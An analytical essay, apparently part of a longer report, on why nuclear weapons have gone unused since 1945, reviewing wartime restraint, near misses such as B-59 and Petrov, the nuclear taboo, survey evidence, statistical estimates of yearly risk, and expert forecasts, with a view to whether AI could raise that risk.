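If AI makes wars more frequent or deadlier, nuclear-armed states will more often face situations where a nuclear weapon might look useful. They have faced such situations since 1945. They have lost wars to weaker enemies, been attacked by states without nuclear weapons, and received false warnings of nuclear attack.

In 1960 the British novelist C. P. Snow wrote that nuclear war within ten years was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. The economist Thomas Schelling recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), that nobody seemed to find this extravagant. He called the absence of nuclear war a stunning achievement, "or, if not achievement, what stunning good fortune". If it was good fortune, it gives no reason to expect that nuclear weapons will remain unused.

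### Wars in which leaders held back

The United States went to war in Korea in 1950 with about 300 atomic bombs, against enemies that had none. That winter, as Chinese armies drove American troops back down the peninsula, President Harry Truman told reporters that using the bomb was under active consideration. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington to argue against it. Truman never used the bomb. Schelling doubts that fear of setting a precedent was a major reason. A more practical reason was that American planners wanted to save the bombs for a possible war with the Soviet Union in Europe.

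President Dwight Eisenhower's administration tried to have nuclear weapons treated as ordinary weapons. In February 1953 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that the United States should "break down this false distinction" between atomic bombs and other weapons. In October Dulles said that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". Weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy paper that described nuclear weapons as "as available for use as other munitions".

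Eisenhower had chances to use nuclear weapons. In 1954 American officials discussed dropping three small atomic bombs to save a French garrison besieged at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. In March 1955, when China was threatening the Taiwanese-held island of Quemoy, Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". China did not invade, so nobody knows whether he meant it. Schelling thinks he was urging a change of attitude and had not decided anything. When a second crisis broke out over Quemoy in 1958, the US Air Force had planned to begin with nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields, but Eisenhower insisted that it start with conventional bombs.

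Lyndon Johnson took the opposite view in 1964. "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon," he said, noting that no nation had used one in 19 "peril-filled years." In February 1968 his commander in Vietnam, General William Westmoreland, began preparing to move nuclear weapons into the country in case the base at Khe Sanh was about to fall. Johnson stopped the preparations. Richard Nixon put nuclear forces on alert in October 1969 to frighten Moscow and Hanoi, but he eventually withdrew US forces from Vietnam without using nuclear weapons.

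In other wars, the nuclear-armed state was the one under attack. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, when Israel probably had a small number of nuclear weapons. Early in the war the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to let the nuclear agency prepare for a "demonstration", an explosion meant as a warning. Meir refused. Her adviser Yisrael Galili worried that Dayan might not pass this on, so he urged her to tell the head of the agency herself. The story comes from Galili's aide Arnan Azaryahu, and much about the episode remains secret. Egyptian troops had crossed the Suez Canal into open desert with no civilians nearby, which made them about as tempting a nuclear target as any army since 1945.

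Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Some of the British warships sent to retake them carried nuclear depth charges, but Margaret Thatcher's government doesn't seem to have considered using them. The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989 and lost. Schelling never came across any public discussion of whether it might use nuclear weapons to avoid that defeat.

### Five near misses

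On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were hunting a Soviet submarine, B-59, without knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo. They dropped practice depth charges, small explosives that served as a signal to surface. According to *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report from the British policy institute Chatham House, Washington had told Moscow about these signals, but Moscow had not told the submarine commanders. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, apparently couldn't reach his headquarters and thought that war might have begun.

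There are conflicting accounts of what happened next. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, remembered the captain, Savitsky, shouting that "we will die, but we will sink them all". According to Orlov, whose account appears in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky then calmed down and surfaced after consulting two officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade.

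According to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents, the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on, firing their cannon past the boat. The captain, Savitsky, ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. He couldn't get below at once because a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

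None of the men who described that order was on the tower to hear it. Arkhipov was there, but he avoided the subject of the nuclear torpedo in his only known public talk about that night, in 1997. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites other accounts in which Savitsky never came close to firing it.

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a Soviet attack of 1,400 missiles, according to documents from the National Security Archive. Software that simulated an attack for a test had somehow got into the live warning display. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the same picture appeared at the Pentagon and two other command centres, so it did not look like a local fault. Ten fighters took off, as did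 the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president on board. Officers then checked directly with the warning radars, which showed no missiles.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused another false alarm. A NORAD computer routinely sent messages reporting that "000" missiles had been launched, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Bomber command saw reports of 2 missiles, then 200, coming from Soviet submarines. Crews started their engines, but the satellites and radars again showed nothing, and commanders called off the alert. The same false alarm happened again three days later. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that engineers could not get the suspect chip to fail in later tests.

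One of these alarms is said to have woken Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. His assistant, William Odom, told him that more than 200 Soviet missiles were coming, then called back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other systems had detected no launches. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, dated the alarm to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980. Odom's notes, published in 2020, raise doubts about Brzezinski's account of the call.

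In September 1983, US-Soviet relations were very bad, and Soviet forces had just shot down a Korean airliner. On the night of the 25th, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the control centre for the Soviet warning satellites when they reported five American missiles. He was supposed to pass this on immediately, because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. Instead he reported a false alarm, because five missiles were far too few for a first strike and the system couldn't find their exhaust trails. He then had to wait 15 to 20 minutes to learn whether he was right. Sunlight reflected towards a satellite had probably caused the warning. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, called it "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war" in Nautilus' *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet*.

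On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket that scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the radar crews had not been told. Officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the "nuclear suitcase", the device he would use to authorise a launch, and within minutes it was clear that the rocket wasn't heading for Russia. Compact's *America Is Sleepwalking Into Nuclear War* counts this among three occasions when nuclear war nearly happened. TFF's *Close calls* (2016), a post on a Swedish peace foundation's blog, argues instead that the risk was very small, because relations were good and the Russians were unlikely to expect an attack. If that is right, the same rocket would have been much more dangerous in September 1983, when relations were far worse.

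### Deterrence, the taboo and luck

The usual explanation is deterrence, the fear of retaliation. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes the theory of the "nuclear revolution", whose supporters believe that the destructive power of nuclear weapons makes leaders cautious in every crisis. The theory predicts that states will not attack an enemy that can hit back with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other, and Schelling attributes this to fear of retaliation.

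But deterrence also implies that a state will use nuclear weapons when they would help and the enemy has none. In all of Schelling's cases of considered or possible use, the target had no nuclear weapons. Some targets had a nuclear-armed backer, though. China signed an alliance with the Soviet Union in February 1950, and Moscow armed both North Vietnam and Egypt, so an American or Israeli nuclear strike could have brought the Soviet Union into the war. That argument doesn't work for Argentina, and it is weak for Afghanistan, because the United States armed the rebels there but would hardly have started a nuclear war for them.

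Nuclear weapons often would not have helped much. In 1967 a group of physicists advising the Pentagon studied the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam and found little military benefit, since small groups of guerrillas in forests make poor targets. The same was true in Afghanistan, and Britain won the Falklands without them. Non-use is harder to explain in wars where the military case was strong, above all in Korea in the winter of 1950 and at the Suez Canal in 1973.

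The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a nuclear taboo has developed, a norm that makes first use illegitimate whatever its military value. A leader under a taboo would not weigh the advantages of a nuclear strike at all. The political scientist T. V. Paul instead describes a "tradition of non-use". In his view, leaders weigh the advantages against the damage to their reputation and the precedent they would set, and a desperate enough leader could still order a strike.

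Dulles's talk of removing the taboo is good evidence that some such restraint existed early on, since he would have had no reason to resent a taboo that nobody felt. Soviet leaders seem to have felt it too. Throughout the 1960s they officially insisted that any war in Europe would be nuclear, yet they spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs there, a capability that would have been useless in such a war.

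Schelling explains why the line between nuclear and conventional weapons holds even for very small nuclear weapons. By the end of the 1950s, engineers could build a nuclear bomb less powerful than the largest conventional ones, so its destructive power could not justify treating it differently. But both sides can recognise the rule "no nuclear weapons" without negotiating, and there is no equally obvious stopping point between small nuclear weapons and large ones. Armies treated poison gas similarly in the Second World War. Critics opposed the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation and does less damage to buildings, because they feared that armies would be more willing to use it and that using it would blur that line.

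The record fits a tradition of non-use better than a strict taboo. Eisenhower, Westmoreland and Dayan all considered nuclear options that a taboo should have made unthinkable. Tannenwald replies that the taboo developed over several decades, which explains the 1950s but less easily explains Dayan in 1973. We also don't know how well a tradition or a taboo would hold under the worst pressure, because no nuclear-armed state has yet chosen to be destroyed rather than use its weapons.

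Neither version of the norm does much to explain why the Petrov and NORAD incidents ended without nuclear use, because a prohibition on first use does not stop a leader who believes that enemy missiles are already in the air. Deterrence doesn't clearly explain it either, since it is the reason for keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes. Another possible explanation is luck. Benoît Pelopidas, a co-author of *Too Close for Comfort*, argues that scholars give too much credit to control. By luck, he means that the world escaped nuclear use even though the methods for preventing it had failed, or for reasons unrelated to them. The equipment blocking the stairs on B-59 is an example. The historian Martin Sherwin went further, attributing the peaceful end of the whole Cuban crisis to what The American Scholar's review, *Saved By Accident*, calls "dumb luck".

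Luck cannot explain the deliberate decisions, though. Meir listened to a proposal and turned it down. Even for the near misses, Arms Control Wonk (2019) suggests that a sense of "human connectedness", rather than luck, kept people like Arkhipov and Petrov from assuming the worst. It may have played a part, but Petrov gave technical reasons, citing the number of missiles and the missing exhaust trails.

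### What people say in surveys

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested whether Americans share the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Participants read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The United States could destroy it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and the expected number of civilian deaths was the same either way. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike's chance varied between groups. About 19 per cent of people preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90 per cent chance, and about half did when the conventional strike had only a 45 per cent chance.

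If people respect a taboo against using a weapon, learning that it works better should not change their minds. Many of those who still opposed the nuclear strike worried mainly that it would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, as Paul expects.

Sagan and Valentino followed this with *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), which describes a much bloodier scenario. Iran has sunk an American aircraft carrier, and the United States has invaded. The United States can either fight on to Tehran, losing an estimated 20,000 more soldiers, or try to force a surrender by destroying the city of Mashhad.

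| Attack on Mashhad | Preferred it to the ground war |
|---|---|
| Conventional bombing, 100,000 civilians killed | 67% |
| Nuclear bomb, 100,000 civilians killed | 56% |
| Nuclear bomb, 2 million civilians killed | 48% |

With the same number of deaths, support was about 11 percentage points lower when the weapon was nuclear. People were somewhat averse to nuclear weapons as such, but not enough for a majority to oppose using one. The two researchers and Janina Dill later found a similar pattern in Britain, France and Israel, where most people would support nuclear use when it was the most effective option, although fewer did when many civilians would die.

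The strongest objection to the survey evidence is that the public doesn't decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, studied records of war games that American officials and officers played during the Cold War. He found that the players were mostly reluctant to use nuclear weapons, for a mixture of reasons. War games don't involve real decisions, but these players knew far more about nuclear weapons than survey respondents do. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that people became less willing to approve a strike after reading a vivid description of what it would do to its victims. A president deciding whether to strike would presumably hear similar descriptions from advisers and allies.

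These replies support the claim that leaders share a norm against using nuclear weapons, but that norm has less public support than one might expect. Voters might not have punished Eisenhower or Nixon for a nuclear strike that worked, and they might not punish a future president for one either. In a war that was going badly, public opinion might even push a president toward using nuclear weapons.

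### How close the near misses came

Lewis and colleagues list 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 and conclude that the world has been lucky. They argue that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying their instructions, and that the risk of inadvertent nuclear use is higher than was widely believed. They add that there may have been more incidents, since governments keep them secret and almost nothing is known about any in China or North Korea.

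In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), the French strategist Bruno Tertrais reviewed the known crises and technical failures and concluded that none came close to nuclear war. He credits cautious leaders and good control over the weapons, and doesn't think luck is needed to explain the record. The historian Francis Gavin is nearly as sceptical, writing in *How Dangerous* (2020) that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962. Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents but declined to say how close any of them came to nuclear war, because experts disagree too much. Chatham House (2022) acknowledges "a great deal of debate" about what counts as a near miss.

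The two sides mostly agree about what happened. They disagree about what would have happened if one person had acted differently, and about whether that person's action was a safeguard or luck. Tertrais argues that an officer who recognises a false alarm is doing his job, while Lewis and colleagues argue that another officer on the same shift might not have recognised it.

The NORAD alarms were still far from causing a nuclear explosion, because radars and satellites contradicted the computers and nobody had yet woken the president. If Petrov had passed on the warning, his superiors might well have noticed that an attack with five missiles made no sense, as Lewis and colleagues concede, and Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, would still have had to order a launch. But Andropov would have had only minutes to decide, and he feared an American first strike. B-59 came much closer to an explosion,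 because Savitsky had no contact with Moscow and, if the later recollections are right, his order only had to reach the torpedo crew.

Tertrais is fairly convincing about the false alarms but much less so about the Soviet submarine B-59. Firing a nuclear torpedo at American destroyers would have been nuclear use even if both governments had stopped there, and they might not have, because this was the height of the Cuban missile crisis.

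The timing of the false alarms was also fortunate. Sagan argues that if the 1979 and 1980 alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation, jumpier officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse. The good record of control that Tertrais describes comes largely from alarms in quieter times.

### What depended on a person

Automation could change how long people have to check a warning, how readily they doubt it and how many of them can refuse an order. After the 1980 false alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that the automated part of the warning system would produce false warnings again. But Brown relied on the people who read the data, and in a memo quoted by Time he assured Carter that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer information.

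Checking the warnings in 1979 and 1980 against radar and satellite data took only a few minutes, but a few minutes may be all there is. In a separate false alarm, the warning system reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom said afterwards that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*. Blair thought the time for checking had shrunk further in the late 1970s, when American war plans began to include launching missiles while an attack was under way. Before that, commanders had expected to wait for firmer confirmation.

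Petrov also had grounds for doubt that his instructions didn't mention. So did Gervase Cowell, who ran British intelligence in Moscow in November 1962. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, was to signal an imminent Soviet attack by making two phone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. Cowell was supposed to report this warning to London. When he received the calls, he guessed correctly that the Soviets had caught Penkovsky and learned the code, and he did not report them. If either man had been wrong, his country would have lost its warning of a real attack, so no military can simply tell its officers to be more sceptical.

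Who had the authority to refuse depended more on where people happened to be. On B-59, firing the nuclear torpedo required the agreement of three senior officers, according to Lewis and colleagues. On the other three submarines in the group, only the captain and the political officer had to agree. Arkhipov was on B-59 because he was the brigade's chief of staff, and he could have sailed on another boat.

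On the same day, an American spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The United States sent two fighters to escort it home. Because of the crisis, both carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Only the president could authorise nuclear use, but each pilot was alone in the cockpit and physically able to fire.

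## Estimating the yearly risk from a record without nuclear use

Historians still argue about how close the near misses came, but 81 years have passed without nuclear use. Simple statistics show that we can learn less about the yearly risk from this record than we might hope.

### What 81 years can rule out

Assume for now that the risk is the same every year and that one year doesn't affect the next. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of getting through n years without nuclear use is

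(1 − p)^n

The table applies this to the past 81 years and to the next century.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

If the risk had been 10 per cent a year, the world would almost certainly have seen nuclear use by now. Statisticians often set the upper limit at the risk that would produce a record this good only one time in twenty. Here that limit is about 3.6 per cent a year.

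The record is much less useful for distinguishing between yearly risks below the limit, especially low ones. Someone who once thought 0.1 per cent and 3 per cent equally likely should now favour the lower figure by about 11 to 1. If the choice were between 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent, they should favour the lower figure by only about 2 to 1.

Yet the low estimates imply very different risks over a century. Even a chance of 1 in 1,000 a year adds up over the long term, as Bunn (2026) points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*. A risk of 1 per cent a year comes to 63 per cent over a century, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe two tempting mistakes: adding up the yearly risks to get 100 per cent, and averaging them to get 1 per cent.

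Turning the record into a single estimate requires an assumption about what one believed before seeing it. Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, treats every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely at the start. If the event has happened in s years out of n, the estimate for next year is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no nuclear use in 81 years, the rule gives a yearly risk of 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent. In effect, it adds two imaginary years to the record, one with nuclear use and one without. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting point, puts more weight on risks close to 0 or 100 per cent. It adds only half an imaginary year of each kind, so the estimate is 0.5/82, or about 0.6 per cent.

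One estimate is twice the other, although both use the same data. Both starting points are rather strange, because they treat a yearly risk above 50 per cent as at least as likely as one below it. Hardly anyone believed that even in 1945, and starting from a lower guess would give a lower estimate.

### Whether to count August 1945

These estimates use a record that begins just after the bombing of Nagasaki. If one counts Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a single case of nuclear use in 82 years, Laplace's rule gives 2/84, or 2.4 per cent, and the Jeffreys prior gives 1.5/83, or 1.8 per cent. Including the year of the bombings roughly doubles the Laplace estimate and triples the Jeffreys estimate.

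Researchers have made this choice differently. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) counts one nuclear war in 74 years, or about 1.4 per cent a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on various catastrophes, some of the 169 participants counted zero past nuclear uses, some one and some two. One team noted that such choices could change the final estimate tenfold or more.

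Baum and colleagues consider the Second World War a poor guide. The United States invented the bomb during that war and was the only country to have it, so it had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation. This argument is convincing for a war between two nuclear-armed states, but less so for a war against an enemy with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. Japan was such an enemy, and the United States bombed Hiroshima only three weeks after its first test. Britain, however, fought a war of that kind in the Falklands and didn't use nuclear weapons. Leaving 1945 out seems the better choice for estimating today's risk.

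### How long a change would take to show

Suppose AI doubled the yearly risk from 0.5 to 1 per cent. Only the years after the change would count as evidence. A year without nuclear use is slightly more likely at the lower risk, by a ratio of 0.995 to 0.99, or about 1.00505. For the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, the number of quiet years t would have to satisfy

1.00505^t = 20

which gives about 600 years. Even if the risk had stayed at 0.5 per cent, the chance of getting through 600 years without nuclear use would be only 5 per cent. The world would very probably see a nuclear weapon used before it had the evidence that AI had not doubled the risk.

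A tenfold rise, from 0.5 to 5 per cent, would be easier to rule out, but that would still take about 65 years without nuclear use. Even nuclear use next year would favour a yearly risk of 1 per cent over 0.5 per cent by only 2 to 1. So anyone who wants to know whether AI raises the risk has to study the steps that lead to nuclear use.

### Near misses as extra evidence

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the cryptographer Martin Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but Hellman thinks the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the coin teetered on its edge, is also evidence about the risk.

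He illustrates this with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000. Then a tyre burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Concorde's tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of these failures had punctured a fuel tank. Engineers could have combined these figures with data on fuel fires in other aircraft and seen the danger before the crash.

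In 2008 Hellman applied the same method to a crisis like the one over Cuba:

yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war = possible triggers per year × chance that a trigger becomes a major crisis × chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use × chance that nuclear use becomes full-scale war

According to Baum and colleagues, Hellman counted three triggers, or 0.06 a year, and only one of them, in 1962, became a major crisis. The first two numbers in his estimate therefore give a rate of one major crisis every fifty years. The historical record has no figures for the other two. Hellman says he put the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use at 1 to 50 per cent, although Baum and colleagues report his range as 10 to 50. The range Hellman gives puts the yearly risk of nuclear use from such crises at between 0.02 and 1 per cent.

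Hellman's newer estimate, about 1 per cent a year for a major nuclear war, has a simpler basis. He considers 10 per cent too high because the world has survived since 1955, when both superpowers had large arsenals. He considers 0.1 per cent too low because it implies the world could continue like this for about 1,000 years. He would expect 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis in that time, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war. One per cent is the order of magnitude between these two limits.

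Hellman's lower limit depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and the Americans who managed it disagreed. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even, while McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. If Kennedy was right, 15 such crises would almost certainly lead to at least one war, but on Bundy's figure the chance is only 14 per cent, so the lower limit would not hold.

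Hellman's figures for single incidents are no more certain. In 1999 a British general refused an American general's order that risked combat with Russian troops at Pristina airport in Kosovo. Hellman suggests a roughly 50 per cent chance that the British general would have obeyed, because one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking. He suggests a chance of about 25 per cent that B-59 would have fired its nuclear torpedo, partly because one of two officers wanted to fire it.

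False alarms provide more data than major crises because they have been much more common. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled how an alarm passes up the American chain of command through a series of emergency conferences until the president hears of it and may order a launch. Rethink Priorities reports their median estimate of the risk that the United States and Russia start a war by mistake as 0.9 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. That range is wider than the one consistent with 81 years without nuclear use.

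Baum and colleagues later built a model of 14 scenarios, which fall into two groups:

yearly rate = (threats × chance that a threat leads to a deliberate first strike) + (false beliefs of being under attack × chance that such a belief leads to a launch)

They did not put numbers into it, because that would have taken "considerable guesswork".

The number of near misses is not, by itself, evidence about the yearly risk. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents over about 72 years. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the next incident leads to nuclear use is 1/62. At 0.83 incidents a year, the estimated yearly risk is 1.3 per cent. Applying the rule to 72 years without nuclear use, ignoring the incidents, gives almost exactly the same figure. If historians found another 60 incidents from the same period, the estimated risk per incident would roughly halve and the yearly estimate would barely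 change.

Near misses help estimate the yearly risk only if one can judge how close each came to nuclear use. Rethink Priorities observes that many of the false alarms ended when officers found no other evidence of an attack. That could mean that the safeguards work, though Rethink Priorities calls this very weak evidence.

### Whether past years resemble future ones

The risk has not been the same every year. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. If Kennedy's estimate of one in three for the crisis was right and every other year carried no risk, the average over 81 years would still be 0.4 per cent. With Bundy's estimate of one in 100, it would be about 0.01 per cent. An average like this is a poor guide to the risk in any particular year, and the number of nuclear-armed states has also grown from one to nine.

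One could count only the years that resemble the present, but a shorter record rules out fewer possible levels of risk. If we count only the five years from 2022 to 2026, when military AI was widespread, the upper limit on the yearly risk is 45 per cent.

Baum and colleagues also raise the problem of survivorship. A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so people looking back at their history will never find such a war, however likely it was. A war that killed most people would have a similar but weaker effect, because fewer people would be left to count it.

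A thought experiment shows how large the effect could be. Many copies of the world start in 1945, each with a 3 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war. After 81 years, about 8 per cent of them have had no such war. If the war kills 90 per cent of humanity and the population doesn't recover, 48 per cent of all the people still alive are in the worlds without a war. A random survivor would then have an almost even chance of living in a world that has had no nuclear war, despite the high risk. If the war kills only 10 million people, about 0.1 per cent of today's population, the share of survivors in worlds without a war is about 8 per cent.

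Philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense to think of oneself as a random survivor. Even if it does, survivorship distorts estimates of the risk of wars that would kill a large share of humanity, but has almost no effect on estimates of the risk of nuclear use in general. A world with a high risk of enormous nuclear wars would probably also have seen some small ones, so the absence of any since 1945 is some evidence against such a high risk.

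### What experts estimate

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts, from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The survey asked for the chance of a nuclear catastrophe before 2045, defined as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within five years. The participants were 110 experts, most of them from universities and think tanks, and 41 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in forecasting contests. They typically spent nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words explaining their answers. Separately, 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

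| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Median per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 1–18.5% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15–2.3% | 0.05% |
| Public | 10% | 1–35% | 0.5% |

The figures in the last column assume the risk is spread evenly over 21 years. These figures are lower than the 0.6 to 1.2 per cent from the historical record, but they describe a narrower event, since many kinds of nuclear use would kill far fewer than 10 million people.

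In the same survey, the median expert put the chance of a deliberate nuclear detonation by 2030, other than a test, at 1 per cent, and the chance of a launch in the mistaken belief that an attack had begun at 1.3 per cent. Together, these imply a risk of nuclear use of very roughly 0.4 per cent a year. The median expert would quadruple the forecast of a catastrophe, to about 20 per cent, on learning that a deliberate detonation was going to happen.

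But these answers are inconsistent. If detonations happened at a rate of 0.4 per cent a year and a fifth of them led to catastrophe, the yearly risk of catastrophe would be 0.08 per cent, a third of what the experts estimated directly. Medians from separate questions need not agree, and the experts may expect more danger after 2030. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to treat 5 per cent as a precise figure.

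Participants also estimated how likely certain wars were by 2030 and how much each war would raise their forecast of a catastrophe. Except for an invasion of Taiwan, a war counted only if the fighting killed more than 500 people in a year.

| Event by 2030 | Chance (experts) | Chance (superforecasters) | Change in risk (experts) | Change in risk (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia fights the United States | 5% | 1.8% | ×3.1 | ×2.8 |
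| Russia fights another NATO member | 10% | 5.5% | ×3 | ×1.9 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% | ×2.3 | ×1.9 |
| India fights Pakistan | 20% | 6.5% | ×1.4 | ×1 |

A war between Russia and the United States would raise the risk most, but the experts thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan five times as likely. If an invasion has a 25 per cent chance of happening and would raise the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 11.5 per cent, cases in which China invades account for 2.9 of the 5 percentage points, or more than half. Yet when asked which rivalry would be the main cause of a catastrophe, the median expert gave China and the United States only about 10 to 15 per cent. The discrepancy may be partly because only 36 experts answered the question about the effect of an invasion.

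Many of the other events did not change the median forecast. One of these events was missile submarines becoming easier to detect, which is one of the main ways AI might weaken deterrence.

Earlier surveys asked about different events over different periods, so the yearly figures are only roughly comparable.

| Forecast | Event | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Use in combat by 2047 | 0.7% |
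| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% |
| Superforecasters, 2018 | Attack by a state that kills at least one person before 2021 | 0.4% |
| 37 superforecasters, 2022 | Use that kills more than 1,000 people by the end of 2030 | 0.5% |

The 2005 figure comes from a survey by the US senator Richard Lugar, in which the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, but this doesn't show that the experts were wrong, since the forecast left an 80 per cent chance of that outcome. However, the forecast is equivalent to 2.2 per cent a year, which is well above the other estimates and would give only a one-in-six chance of 81 years without nuclear use.

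Rethink Priorities averaged several of these forecasts with its historical figure to get a nuclear war risk of about 1.1 per cent a year. The average is hard to interpret because it mixes different events and includes the 1945 bombings.

It is also unclear whether experts or superforecasters deserve more trust, and neither group has had an actual nuclear war on which to practise forecasting. Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts from 1988 and 1997 and found that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons. They also suspected that specialists exaggerate the dangers they study because their careers depend on those dangers. Superforecasters have a better general record, but Williams and colleagues concede that most of the evidence for it concerns forecasts one to six months ahead.

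### Forecasts for 2026

Few of the newest assessments estimate the probability of nuclear use. In the autumn of 2025, after Russian jets had entered NATO airspace, the forecasting group Sentinel estimated the risk if NATO shot down a Russian jet by March 2026. Its forecasters gave a 1.2 per cent chance that Russia would then use a nuclear weapon offensively by the end of 2026, with individual answers from 0.3 to 7 per cent. Their estimate without such a clash was presumably lower.

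The estimate depends heavily on which events count. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, the crowd gave a much higher probability, about 29 per cent, for the question *Before 1 January 2027, will a nuclear device be detonated*. But a nuclear test would count, and the chance of a test probably accounts for most of that figure.

Other recent warnings give no probability of nuclear use. In January the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the Doomsday Clock four seconds closer to midnight (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026), which expresses a panel's opinion that the danger has grown. In September allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) reported on a United Nations survey of 1,300 people, 76 per cent of whom expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within seven years. The survey question did not specify nuclear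 war. Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, describes a Lancet study that ranks those two dangers highest among 17 threats to human health.

### How far forecasters disagree

Median forecasts hide enormous disagreement. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, held three workshops in 2024 with 36 nuclear experts, country specialists, skilled forecasters and others. They considered imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, each of which began with 25 deaths. For each one, the participants estimated the chance of escalation from one stage to the next:

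1. The crisis kills another 100 people.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary attacks an American state with nuclear weapons.

For one of the China crises, estimates of the probability of reaching the last stage, a nuclear attack on an American state, differed by a factor of about 10^20. They ranged from about 1 in 10^21 to about 1 in 11.

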